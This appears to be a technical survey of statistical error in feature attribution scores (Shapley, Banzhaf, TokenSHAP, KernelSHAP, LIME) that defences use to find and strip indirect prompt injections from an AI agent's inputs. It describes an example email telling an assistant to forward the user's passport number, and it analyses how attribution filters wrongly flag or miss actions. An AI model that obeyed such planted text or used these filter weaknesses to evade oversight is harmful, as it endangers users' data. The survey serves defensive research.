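# Uncertainty in feature attribution scores used to filter or edit AI inputs

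## Attribution scores, rankings and the interventions that rest on them

A feature attribution score estimates how much one part of an input contributed to a model's output. Such scores began as a way to explain predictions to people, but some safety systems for language models now act on them. These systems find the part of the prompt with the highest score and remove it, edit it, or stop the action it seems to have caused. An error in the score can therefore lead the system to remove or edit the wrong text, or to stop the wrong action.

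*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant whose user asks for a summary of the day's unread messages and a draft reply to each. One message contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's passport number to an outside address. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, which means instructions that an attacker hides in outside content, such as an email or web page, for an AI agent to read and follow. Suppose the assistant proposes to send the number, and that sentence has a far higher attribution score than anything else in the inbox. The software must then decide whether to delete the sentence and run the assistant again.

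Deleting the attacker's sentence is right here, and leaving it in would be a missed removal. But a colleague's email might contain the sentence "please reply to my new address instead", which would influence the assistant's next action just as strongly. Deleting that sentence would make the assistant reply to the wrong address. This would be a wrong removal, in which the software filters, edits or blocks something harmless.

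### From a prompt to a score

Attribution starts by dividing the input into segments, the units that receive scores. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses sentences, but a segment can also be a token (a word or piece of a word), a document, or the result of a tool such as a web search. The software then runs the model on coalitions, which are subsets of the segments with the rest left out.

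A value function assigns each coalition a number. Cohen-Wang and colleagues started from the probability that the model would still produce its original response. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (*llmSHAP*, 2025) had the model write a new answer for each coalition and measured how similar it was to the answer from the full prompt. Here, $N$ is the set of all $n$ segments and $v(S)$ is the value of coalition $S$.

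The simplest score is the leave-one-out score, the change in value when one segment goes and all the others stay:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It averages the contribution of segment $i$ over every coalition that the segment could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

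The bracketed term is the gain from adding segment $i$ to coalition $S$. The fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when segments are added in random order (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The Shapley value is therefore the average gain from adding a segment, taken over all possible orders.

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values can differ a great deal on the same prompt. For example, an email might contain an account number, an amount and an instruction to pay. The assistant proposes the payment only when it has read all three, so the value is 1 for the full set and 0 for every smaller coalition. Removing any one part lowers the value from 1 to 0, so each part has a leave-one-out score of 1. These scores add up to 3, although the value of the full set is only 1. The Shapley value averages a part's contribution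 over the six orders in which the parts could arrive. The account number raises the value only when it arrives last, which happens in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6, or one third. The same holds for the amount and the instruction, so the three Shapley values add up to 1.

Both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out gives the effect of deleting only one part, while the Shapley value gives that part's share of the total. A filter that deletes everything scoring above 0.5 would delete all three parts if it used leave-one-out scores and none if it used Shapley values.

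If an attacker repeats an instruction in three separate sentences, any one of which is enough to trigger the action, each sentence has a leave-one-out score of 0, because the other two still trigger it. Each has a Shapley value of one third, because a sentence raises the value only when it is added first. The payment email has the same Shapley values, even though deleting one of its segments stops the action and deleting one of these sentences does not. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two prompts, but they give every copy of a repeated instruction the same score as irrelevant text.

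The repetition can be unintentional. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical question about a television season's release date. The prompt contains an injected command to output a certain date and a separate text that genuinely announces the same date. Either text alone can lead the model to give that date, so removing the injected command barely lowers the answer's probability.

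A gradient score involves no removal. Inside the model each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it, and the gradient measures how fast the probability of some chosen output changes as that vector moves slightly. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, use the length of the gradient as the token's score:

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \bigl\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \bigr\rVert_2$$

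Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $y$ is a fixed sentence in which the model agrees to help. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all tokens. However, a gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the prompt, and removing a token is not a small change. Wang and colleagues also found gradients too noisy to trace long prompts well.

The amount of computation required explains much of the choice between these methods. Leave-one-out needs one evaluation of the full prompt and one more for each segment. An exact Shapley value requires evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ segments, more than a million for 20 segments, so in practice software estimates it from a sample of coalitions.

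### What software does with a score

Deleting text is the bluntest use of attribution scores. To improve answers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the $k$ highest-scoring sentences, drop the rest, and have the model answer again from the shorter text. A sentence is wrongly dropped when its score is too low. A security filter instead deletes the highest-scoring sentences.

Software can also weaken or rewrite a segment instead of deleting it. Hu and colleagues multiply the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens by a number between 0 and 1, because earlier studies had found that outright deletion considerably worsened the model's performance on harmless prompts. In *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a second language model edits the suspicious text, which is meant to remove commands and leave facts in place.

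Other systems intervene on the agent's next action instead of changing the text. He et al. rerun the agent on a version of the outside content that is less able to command it, and block any tool call the agent does not make again.

The decision can also go to a person. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the model's attention (its internal weighting of earlier text) to estimate which parts of a conversation a tool call depends on. Their system hides the irrelevant parts and asks the user to confirm only when it cannot establish that the call is safe. They warn that users who must confirm every call tire of it and start approving without thought. The guard in *Safety Sentry* (2026) also chooses between executing a call, asking a human and refusing, but it judges the call and its context directly, without computing attribution scores.

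Most of these systems use less of the score than one might expect. Wang and colleagues return a list of the top $K$ texts. Hu and colleagues weaken the top quarter of tokens, whatever the scores in that quarter happen to be. Kim and colleagues compare each piece of outside text with the user's own request and flag it if

$$\bar\Delta_{\text{text}} > \bar\Delta_{\text{user}} - \tau$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is a leave-one-out score, namely the drop in the log-probability of the proposed action divided by the action's length in tokens, and $\tau$ is a margin that the operator sets. With $\tau = 0$, the system flags any text that outscores the user.

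Each of these interventions depends on whether a segment's score falls above or below a cutoff. Suppose four sentences score 0.90, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.05, and the software deletes the top two. An error of 0.03 in each score can swap the middle two, causing the software to delete the wrong one, but it cannot change what happens to the first or last. An error of 0.30 in the top score alone might change nothing. A scoring method's average error is therefore a poor guide by itself to how often the intervention goes wrong, which also depends on how many segments score close to the cutoff.

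### Random error, design choices and validity

Some error comes from chance. A different sample of coalitions gives a slightly different estimate, and a language model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. Averaging over more samples or runs reduces this error. *LLM Attribution Classes*, part of the documentation for the attribution library Captum, describes a setting for the number of trials to average scores over, which is one by default. For Shapley values estimated from random orders of arrival, Sarpong and Commey note that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

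The usual measure of chance error is the standard error, the standard deviation an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole procedure many times. It is the square root of the variance, so halving it takes four times as many runs. In the payment example, each random order gives the account number a contribution of 1 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. An estimate from 100 orders has a standard error of about 0.047, and one from 400 orders about 0.024. If the software deletes anything that scores above 0.40, it wrongly deletes the account number about 8% of the time with 100 orders and roughly 0.2% of the time with 400. With a cutoff of 0.60, it would almost never make this mistake, even with 100 orders.

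A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values around an estimate, often about two standard errors to either side. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the 95% describes the procedure rather than any single interval. Over many valid uses, 95% of the intervals contain the true value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test (say, that two sentences have equal scores) and all the other assumptions of the statistical model were correct. It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a 2026 review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

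More runs do not reduce a score's dependence on design choices, such as what "removing" a segment means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cut the text out, but note that they could have replaced it with a placeholder. Sarpong and Commey show how much this kind of choice can affect scores in an example without random error, where a model multiplies two inputs that both equal 1. Compared with a reference in which both inputs are 0, each input gets a score of one half. If the reference instead keeps the first input at 1 and sets only the second to 0, the first gets a score of 0 and the second gets 1.

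The target of the attribution is another such choice. Captum can attribute either the probability of the output or its logarithm. Switching between them cannot reorder leave-one-out scores, because the logarithm rises whenever the probability does. But it shifts every score relative to a fixed cutoff, and with three or more segments it can reorder Shapley values. Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean identical order. A confidence interval computed under one set of choices does not cover the differences that other choices would produce.

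A score can also be precise and stable across reasonable design choices, but still measure something other than what the decision needs. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built an experiment to isolate this validity problem in *Influence Is Not Authority*. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. Either the user supplies Alice's account number, or the agent looks it up with a legitimate banking tool. The user has authorised the same transfer in both cases. They built 24 matched pairs like this and scored them with a reconstruction of the CausalArmor comparison, in which a lower score means more support from outside text and so looks more like an attack.

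Moving the value from the user to the tool made all 24 cases look more like an attack, under both scoring models. The average shift was −1.18 with Llama (95% confidence interval −1.28 to −1.08) and −1.01 with Gemma (−1.15 to −0.88). Both intervals are narrow and far from zero, so the shift is real, and more cases would only measure it more precisely. The score measured influence correctly, since nearly all of the shift came from the value that moved. But the filter's decision should depend on whether the user authorised the action, which the move did not change.

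The score did carry some information about authorisation. When Ahad and colleagues replaced the action with one the user had not authorised, such as a transfer to somebody else, it fell by a further 0.53 and 0.46 on average, less than half the shift from the harmless change. With the cutoff at zero, the harmless change altered the decision in 20 of the 24 cases for Llama and 18 for Gemma, always from allowing the action to flagging it. A cutoff low enough to avoid every false flag caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. The cases are constructed, so these figures do not estimate how often a deployed filter would fail like this, but the situation is an ordinary one. In a separate set of harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request outweighed the outside text in 75% of decisions when the user had supplied the necessary value, and in 17% when the agent had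 to look it up.

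## TokenSHAP: sampling error and confidence intervals for single scores

TokenSHAP estimates how much each token of a prompt contributed to a language model's answer. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) describes the scores as Shapley values estimated from a sample of coalitions. The method needs only the text of the model's answers, so it works with commercial models whose internals are private. It returns one number per token, with no standard error or confidence interval. A token that scores 0.12 on one run might score 0.05 on the next, so a filter that deletes every token scoring above 0.10 would delete it the first time and keep it the second.

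### How TokenSHAP scores a prompt

TokenSHAP splits the prompt into $n$ segments, which can be tokens or longer strings, and records the model's answer to the full prompt. It then removes each segment in turn, which gives $n$ leave-one-out coalitions (subsets of the segments). It adds random coalitions, up to a user-set share of all possible coalitions (the sampling ratio). It joins the segments in each coalition into a shorter prompt and has the model answer it.

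The value of a coalition is the similarity between its answer and the original answer. TokenSHAP turns each answer into a TF-IDF vector, a list of word counts that gives more weight to rarer words, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The result is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. A faithful paraphrase can therefore get a low value, and another similarity measure could rank the segments differently.

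The score of segment $i$ is a difference between two averages:

$$\hat\phi_i = \operatorname{avg}\{v(S) : i \in S\} - \operatorname{avg}\{v(S) : i \notin S\}$$

The software computes both averages over the coalitions it has evaluated. Finally, Horovicz and Goldshmidt normalise the scores to make them comparable across prompts and models, but they give no formula. One adaptation of the code on the software-sharing site Hugging Face, with a copyright line naming "The TokenSHAP Authors", subtracts the lowest score from each score and divides the result by the range, so the lowest-scoring segment always gets 0 and the highest-scoring gets 1.

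Rescaling each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 is dangerous for a filter with a fixed cutoff. Raw scores of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 in one prompt become 0, 0.5 and 1, as do raw scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in another. A filter that deletes everything above 0.8 would delete a segment from both prompts, although no segment in the first had much effect. Rescaling also magnifies chance error, so an error of 0.001 in a raw score from the first prompt becomes an error of 0.5. Cutoffs and confidence intervals should both apply to the raw scores.

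The published pseudocode contains what looks like a slip. It sets the number of coalitions to the smaller of $n$ and the sampling ratio times $2^n - 1$. That number can never exceed $n$, and the leave-one-out coalitions use all of it, so software that followed the pseudocode literally would never draw a random coalition. Horovicz and Goldshmidt presumably meant the larger of the two numbers, because they go on to test what extra coalitions do. But a user who sets the sampling ratio to 0 gets the same result on purpose, and the formula then simplifies to

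$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{LOO}_i - \overline{\text{LOO}}\right)$$

where $\overline{\text{LOO}}$ is the average leave-one-out score of all segments. These are leave-one-out scores shifted to average zero. They rank the segments exactly as leave-one-out does.

### What the experiments tested

In the first of two experiments, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. A good method should give the inserted words lower scores than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they had the language model Llama 3 rate the words directly, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so chance or the way the experiment pooled its prompts can apparently produce a gap of 0.017. TokenSHAP's gap is about twice as large, but without standard errors it is hard to tell how much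 of it is real.

In the second experiment, Horovicz and Goldshmidt used cosine similarity to measure how well sampled scores match exact ones at sampling ratios from 0 to 1. Including the leave-one-out coalitions kept the match fairly stable at low ratios. A ratio of about 0.2 could add noise without improving accuracy, and the estimates improved clearly only from 0.4 upwards. A ratio of 0.4 requires 409 model runs for 10 tokens and about 419,000 for 20.

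Cosine similarity is also a weak test for a filter, because it hardly changes when two close scores swap places. In the earlier example of four sentences scoring 0.90, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.05, swapping the middle two scores makes the filter delete the wrong sentence, but the cosine similarity to the true scores is still above 0.999.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt acknowledge that scores may vary slightly between runs and that this could matter in sensitive applications. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) extended the method from tokens to the tools an AI agent can call. To test stability, Horovicz ran it three times on nine prompts with three tools. The average cosine similarity between runs was 0.945, and the expected tool scored highest every time. On one arithmetic question, however, the calculator's score ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. Software that kept only tools scoring above 0.8 would keep the calculator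 on some runs and drop it on others. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the one observed.

### Why the scores need not be Shapley values

More sampling reduces random error, but it only brings the result closer to the value that the procedure estimates. When the procedure takes the difference between the averages with and without a segment, that value is usually not the segment's Shapley value.

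Suppose the software draws coalitions uniformly, so that every subset is equally likely. Among the coalitions that contain segment $i$, every combination of the other segments is then equally likely, and the same holds among those without it. With enough samples, the difference between the two averages approaches

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

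This is the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) introduced the same difference of averages specifically to estimate this value, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses that estimator as a baseline.

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, while the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. Most coalitions are medium-sized, so very small and very large ones count for much less in the Banzhaf value than in the Shapley value. With 20 segments, the gain from adding a segment to the other 19 has a weight of 1/20 in the Shapley value and 1/524,288 in the Banzhaf value.

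In the three-part payment email described earlier, only the full prompt has value 1. Four of the eight coalitions contain the account number, and their values average one quarter. The other four all have value 0, so the difference in averages is one quarter, while the Shapley value is one third. A filter that deletes parts scoring above 0.30 would delete all three parts with Shapley values and none with the difference in averages.

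| Score | Each part of the payment email | Each copy of an instruction repeated three times |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| TokenSHAP formula, leave-one-out coalitions only | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value exceeds the Banzhaf value by a larger factor as more parts become necessary. If an action needs all $n$ parts, each part has a Shapley value of $1/n$ and a Banzhaf value of $1/2^{n-1}$. For ten parts these are 0.1 and about 0.002.

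Shapley and Banzhaf values can also rank segments differently. Suppose the three payment parts add 0.78 to the value only when all three are present, and a fourth sentence adds 0.22 whatever else is present. The Shapley values are 0.26 for each payment part and 0.22 for the fourth sentence. The Banzhaf values are 0.195 and 0.22. Software that deleted only the top segment would delete one of the payment parts if it used Shapley values, and the fourth sentence if it used Banzhaf values.

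The quantity TokenSHAP actually estimates also depends on the sampling ratio. At a ratio of 0, it is the shifted leave-one-out score, and near 1 it is close to the Banzhaf value. The TokenSHAP Authors adaptation estimates a different quantity because it first picks a coalition size at random and never includes the full prompt. On the payment email, every coalition it ran would have a value of 0, so all three parts would get the default score of 0.5.

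The Banzhaf value can still be a reasonable choice. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) deliberately used it to study how prompts that mention a number bias a model's estimates. It divided each prompt into four fields and evaluated all 16 coalitions, so there was no sampling error. The problem arises when software reports Banzhaf values as Shapley values, especially if someone chose the cutoff for Shapley values.

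According to *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023), an estimator that uses every coalition for every Shapley value must consider both whether a coalition contains segment $i$ and the coalition's size, and these two are enough. A simple correction is to average the values separately for each size and then give all sizes equal weight. In the payment email, the coalitions with the account number average 0 at size one, 0 at size two and 1 at size three. The mean is one third, the correct Shapley value.

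### The standard error of a sampled score

The most direct way to estimate the Shapley value of segment $i$ is to add the segments in random order and record the contribution $D = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of segments added before $i$. The average of $D$ over $m$ random orders is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single contribution. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of $m$ contributions has variance $m\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/m$. The standard error is the square root of this, with the sample standard deviation $s_i$ in place of the unknown $\sigma$:

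$$\text{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(D_{ik} - \hat\phi_i)^2$$

By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent draws is approximately normal, so a 95% interval is $\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) relies on the same approximation for its tests on ranks.

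Suppose the contributions of two sentences each have a standard deviation of 0.2, with 50 samples for each sentence. The standard error is $0.2/\sqrt{50} = 0.028$, and the interval extends about 0.055 to either side of the score. Scores of 0.12 and 0.08 would then have intervals of 0.065 to 0.175 and 0.025 to 0.135, respectively.

These intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear, so it is better to calculate the uncertainty of the difference itself. With independent samples, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.028^2 + 0.028^2} = 0.04$, as large as the difference. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.04 to 0.12, so these data are not enough to tell which sentence scores higher.

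The interval around an observed difference of 0.04 would exclude zero with about 193 samples per sentence. But if the true difference is 0.04, the interval would still include zero about half the time at that sample size. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 393 samples per sentence. Each sample needs two model runs, one with the sentence and one without, so 20 sentences would need 15,720 runs.

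Using the same random orders for all segments takes fewer runs. An order of 20 segments needs 19 new runs and gives one contribution for every segment. But the contributions within an order always add up to the same total, so when one is high the others tend to be low. In the payment email, exactly one part contributes 1 in each order, so the difference between two parts has a standard deviation of 0.82 per order, compared with 0.67 if the contributions were independent. To account for this, the software can subtract one part's contribution from the other's within each order and apply the standard error formula to these differences.

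TokenSHAP's difference of averages has a standard error too. If coalitions are drawn independently, it is the square root of $s_1^2/m_1 + s_0^2/m_0$, where the first term is for coalitions with the segment and the second is for those without it. The resulting confidence interval estimates the Banzhaf value. If the software drew 400 coalitions of the payment email, with repeats allowed, it would report about 0.25 ± 0.06. The Shapley value of 0.33 lies outside that interval, and further sampling would narrow the interval around the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value.

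### When the normal interval fails

The normal interval assumes that the draws are independent and that there are enough of them for their average to be roughly normal. Even a fairly large sample may be too small to meet the second condition for a segment that rarely matters. Suppose an action needs 20 parts at once. Each part contributes 1 when it is added last and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.05. In about 8% of samples of 50 random orders, a given part is never added last. Its estimated score and sample standard deviation are then both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and excludes the true value.

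*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) tested how often 95% normal intervals for feature importance contain the true value, using simulated data with five features, three of which mattered. Across four settings, the intervals for the three real features contained the true value in 96% to 98% of cases. For the two features with no importance, coverage ranged from 86% to 100%. The paper attributes this variation to the small number of repetitions, 50 per setting. That may be right, but if true coverage were 95%, a setting would show coverage of 86% or lower only about 1% of the time. Poor coverage for unimportant features matters because an interval that wrongly excludes zero makes irrelevant text look influential. The study measured importance across a whole population, so its figures do not apply directly to scores for one prompt.

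The bootstrap does not need a formula. The software draws a new set of coalitions from those it has already evaluated, keeping the set the same size and allowing repeats, then recalculates the scores. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the recalculated scores estimates the standard error. This requires no new model runs and also works for scores that are not simple averages. However, it cannot reveal what the original sample missed. If all 50 contributions in the 20-part example are 0, every bootstrap sample will also be all zeros.

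The ordinary bootstrap also assumes that the original draws were independent and could repeat, but many programs never evaluate the same coalition twice. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, points out that once software has evaluated every coalition, the Shapley values have no sampling error. The ordinary bootstrap would still give a nonzero error estimate. For a simple average over a random share $f$ of all coalitions, sampling without repeats multiplies the variance by $1 - f$. At $f = 0.4$, the ordinary bootstrap would therefore overstate the standard error of that average by about 29%.

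Aanes proposes a "symmetric bootstrap" as a correction. Each evaluated coalition appears zero, one or two times in each new sample, and as many coalitions are left out as appear twice. If the software has evaluated 20 of 40 coalitions, each new sample leaves out 5, includes 10 once and includes 5 twice. As the evaluated share grows, fewer coalitions are left out or included twice, and the estimated error shrinks to zero.

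Aanes tested the method on a model of life expectancy by comparing bootstrap standard deviations with the actual spread over 300 fresh samples. With 16 features and 402 coalitions, the symmetric bootstrap matched the actual spread closely, while the bootstrap built into shapr, an R package for Shapley values, gave standard deviations that were too small for most features. With only 5 features and 16 coalitions, the symmetric bootstrap's standard deviations were sometimes slightly too low and shapr's slightly too high. An older correction, the doubled half bootstrap, performed poorly, and about 50 of every 300 of its samples had too little variety to calculate scores. Aanes did not measure how often the resulting confidence intervals contain the true score.

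### Intervals for KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates all Shapley values at once by regression. It looks for scores $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_n$ whose sums best match the values of the coalitions, by minimising

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(S)\Bigl(v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression in which the scores must add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. With these weights, the best fit over all coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values, but in practice KernelSHAP uses only a sample of coalitions. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that if every segment contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, the estimates are exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions. Sampling error therefore comes from interactions, such as three segments that trigger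 a payment only when all three are present.

A regression score is not an average of independent contributions, so $s/\sqrt{m}$ does not apply. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, estimate the variance from small batches instead. While the software collects $m$ coalitions in total, it also calculates separate scores from batches of $b$ coalitions. It measures how much these batch scores vary, then scales the result down:

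$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\beta_m) \approx \frac{b}{m}\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\beta_b)$$

If scores from batches of 100 coalitions have a standard deviation of 0.06, the score from 1,600 coalitions should have a standard deviation of $0.06 \times \sqrt{100/1600} = 0.015$. This calculation assumes that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, which Covert and Lee observed in their experiments but could not prove for KernelSHAP. Very small batches are risky because some may have barely enough coalitions to determine the scores. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) tried three ways of estimating KernelSHAP's variance (the bootstrap, a least-squares formula and a batch method) and found that one was occasionally badly wrong.

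Covert and Lee also derived a version of KernelSHAP whose estimates are provably unbiased and approximately normal in large samples. Its confidence intervals have a firmer basis, but its scores vary much more. On four datasets, it needed between 90 and about 17,000 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy as their fastest version, ordinary KernelSHAP with paired sampling. Paired sampling draws each coalition together with its complement, the set of all segments it lacks. Pairing alone made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. The two coalitions in a pair are not independent, so a bootstrap or batch calculation should keep them together.

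Their stopping rule ends sampling when the largest standard error falls below a fraction $t$, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the software can forecast how long this will take. If the largest standard error is 0.02 after 1,000 samples and the scores span 0.4, the ratio is 0.05. Reaching 0.01 means cutting the error to a fifth, which takes 25 times as many samples, or 25,000. In tests, the forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as sampling continued.

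The rule compares the error with the full range of scores, but a filter's decision may depend on two neighbouring scores that differ by much less. If no segment has much influence, the range is close to zero and the rule may never be satisfied. Covert and Lee show 95% intervals for their scores but do not report how often such intervals contain the true values.

Later methods mostly aim for smaller errors from the same number of runs. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit a model that predicts the value of any coalition and whose Shapley values are easy to compute, then use sampling to correct its errors. The resulting error can be 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than that of sampling random orders. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) updates its scores in rounds, averaging each new estimate with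 earlier ones to reduce the variance, and stops by a rule like Covert and Lee's. For a filter, gains of this size may matter more than a better interval, since they could make it practical to separate close scores.

### Sampling until a selection is stable

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of an input. It usually reports only the few most important features. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one patient from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 altered copies each time. Only three features appeared consistently among the top five.

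Their method, S-LIME, chooses the number of copies automatically. LIME can select features one at a time, picking at each step the feature that correlates most strongly with what the linear model has not yet explained. S-LIME compares the best candidate with the second best and estimates whether a fresh sample would put them in the same order. If the evidence is too weak, it enlarges the sample from $n$ to

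$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_{\text{needed}}}{z_{\text{observed}}}\right)^2$$

and starts again. Here $z_{\text{observed}}$ is the difference between the candidates divided by its standard error, and $z_{\text{needed}}$ is the threshold for the chosen confidence level. With 1,000 copies, an observed 0.82 and a threshold of 1.645, S-LIME would increase the sample to about 4,000.

Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. Over 20 runs on the breast cancer example, the average index for the top five features was 0.59 for LIME and 0.85 for S-LIME. The difference was larger for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs. On two patients, with selections of one to five features, the index was between 0.17 and 0.37 for LIME and between 0.78 and 1 for S-LIME.

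When two features matter equally, no sample size will separate them, so S-LIME limits the number of copies (to 10,000 in the first example and 100,000 in the second). At the limit, it runs once more without any test and returns its selection in the usual form. A filter would need a signal that S-LIME had reached the limit, because the last choice may be close to random.

S-LIME's tests are also less strict than their nominal confidence level suggests. They compare only the top two candidates at each step, although the third might actually be the best. Zhou and colleagues describe a correction for this but did not use it, because they saw no loss of performance without it. S-LIME also repeats the test each time it enlarges the sample. Goldwasser and Hooker explain that sampling until a standard test succeeds raises the rate of false conclusions, because each round is another chance to succeed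 by luck.

### Credible intervals and the number of samples still needed

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP extend LIME and KernelSHAP to give an interval for every score. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) treat the model's output for each altered input as a weighted sum of the features present plus a normally distributed error. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for the scores before any data, and update it with the observed outputs. A 95% credible interval contains the score with 95% probability if the prior and the error model are right. With the default, nearly uninformative prior on the size of the error, the interval is centred on the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP score. Strong priors made the intervals unreliable in the paper's tests.

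The error term is doubtful because, if a classifier always returns the same output for the same input, the gap between its output and the linear model is not random. In the payment email, no linear model can reproduce a payment that requires all three parts. This mismatch would keep BayesSHAP's intervals wider than zero even after it had evaluated every coalition and found the exact Shapley values.

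Slack and colleagues measured coverage by computing intervals from 100 altered inputs and checking whether they contained the scores computed from 10,000. They did this for 13 sets of cases, including criminal records, loan applications, handwritten digits and photographs. BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the reference score between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time. Coverage for BayesSHAP ranged from 87.9% to 98.4% and was below 90% on four of the 13 sets. At 87.9% coverage, the intervals missed the reference score 12.1% of the time, more than twice the intended 5%. None of the 13 sets involved a language model, whose answers to the same prompt can vary from run to run.

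They also report that their methods are 53% more stable on average than LIME and SHAP. That figure measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly, whereas S-LIME provides stability when the calculation is repeated on the same input.

The most practical part for a filter is the estimate of how many more samples it needs. After a first batch of $S$ altered inputs, the number still required is

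$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

where $s^2$ measures how badly the linear model fits so far, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of the altered inputs, $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and $W$ is the desired width. With $S = 200$, $s^2 = 0.02$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and $W = 0.02$, the formula gives about 1,340 more samples. Although the paper describes $W$ as the width of the interval, the formula treats it as the distance from the centre to one end. Someone who wants the whole interval to be 0.02 wide should set $W$ to 0.01, which raises the figure to about 5,950.

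On images of the digit 4, taking $G$ more samples gave intervals close to the requested width. The number needed varied between images from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting, and reached 20,000 at stricter ones. If prompts vary as much, a filter that uses the same number of samples for every prompt will take more than it needs for some and act on very uncertain scores for others. If it computed $G$ first, it could send a prompt to a person when a reliable score would need too many samples.

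A newer approach predicts a score's range from past inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) calculates Shapley values for whole types of input, such as text or images, on a set of calibration examples. It uses these to build an interval for the Shapley value of a new example, with a coverage guarantee that does not depend on large samples. Such guarantees generally require the new example to come from the same population as the calibration examples. They may not hold for prompts written to get past a filter, because attackers have a strong incentive to make those prompts unlike the calibration examples.

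## StableSHAP: testing whether a ranking is right

Many filters use only the order of the scores. A filter that deletes the five highest-scoring segments works correctly as long as the right five rank highest, even if their scores are inaccurate. Confidence intervals for single scores, like those discussed for TokenSHAP, do not give the probability that the right five rank highest.

Suppose two sentences have the same true score. One will still get a higher estimated score, and the software might then use a one-sided test with a 5% error rate to check whether that sentence's true score is higher. The error rate would be 5% if the software had picked the sentence before seeing the estimates. Because it picks whichever sentence came out on top, chance can produce a false conclusion in favour of either one, so the real error rate is 10%.

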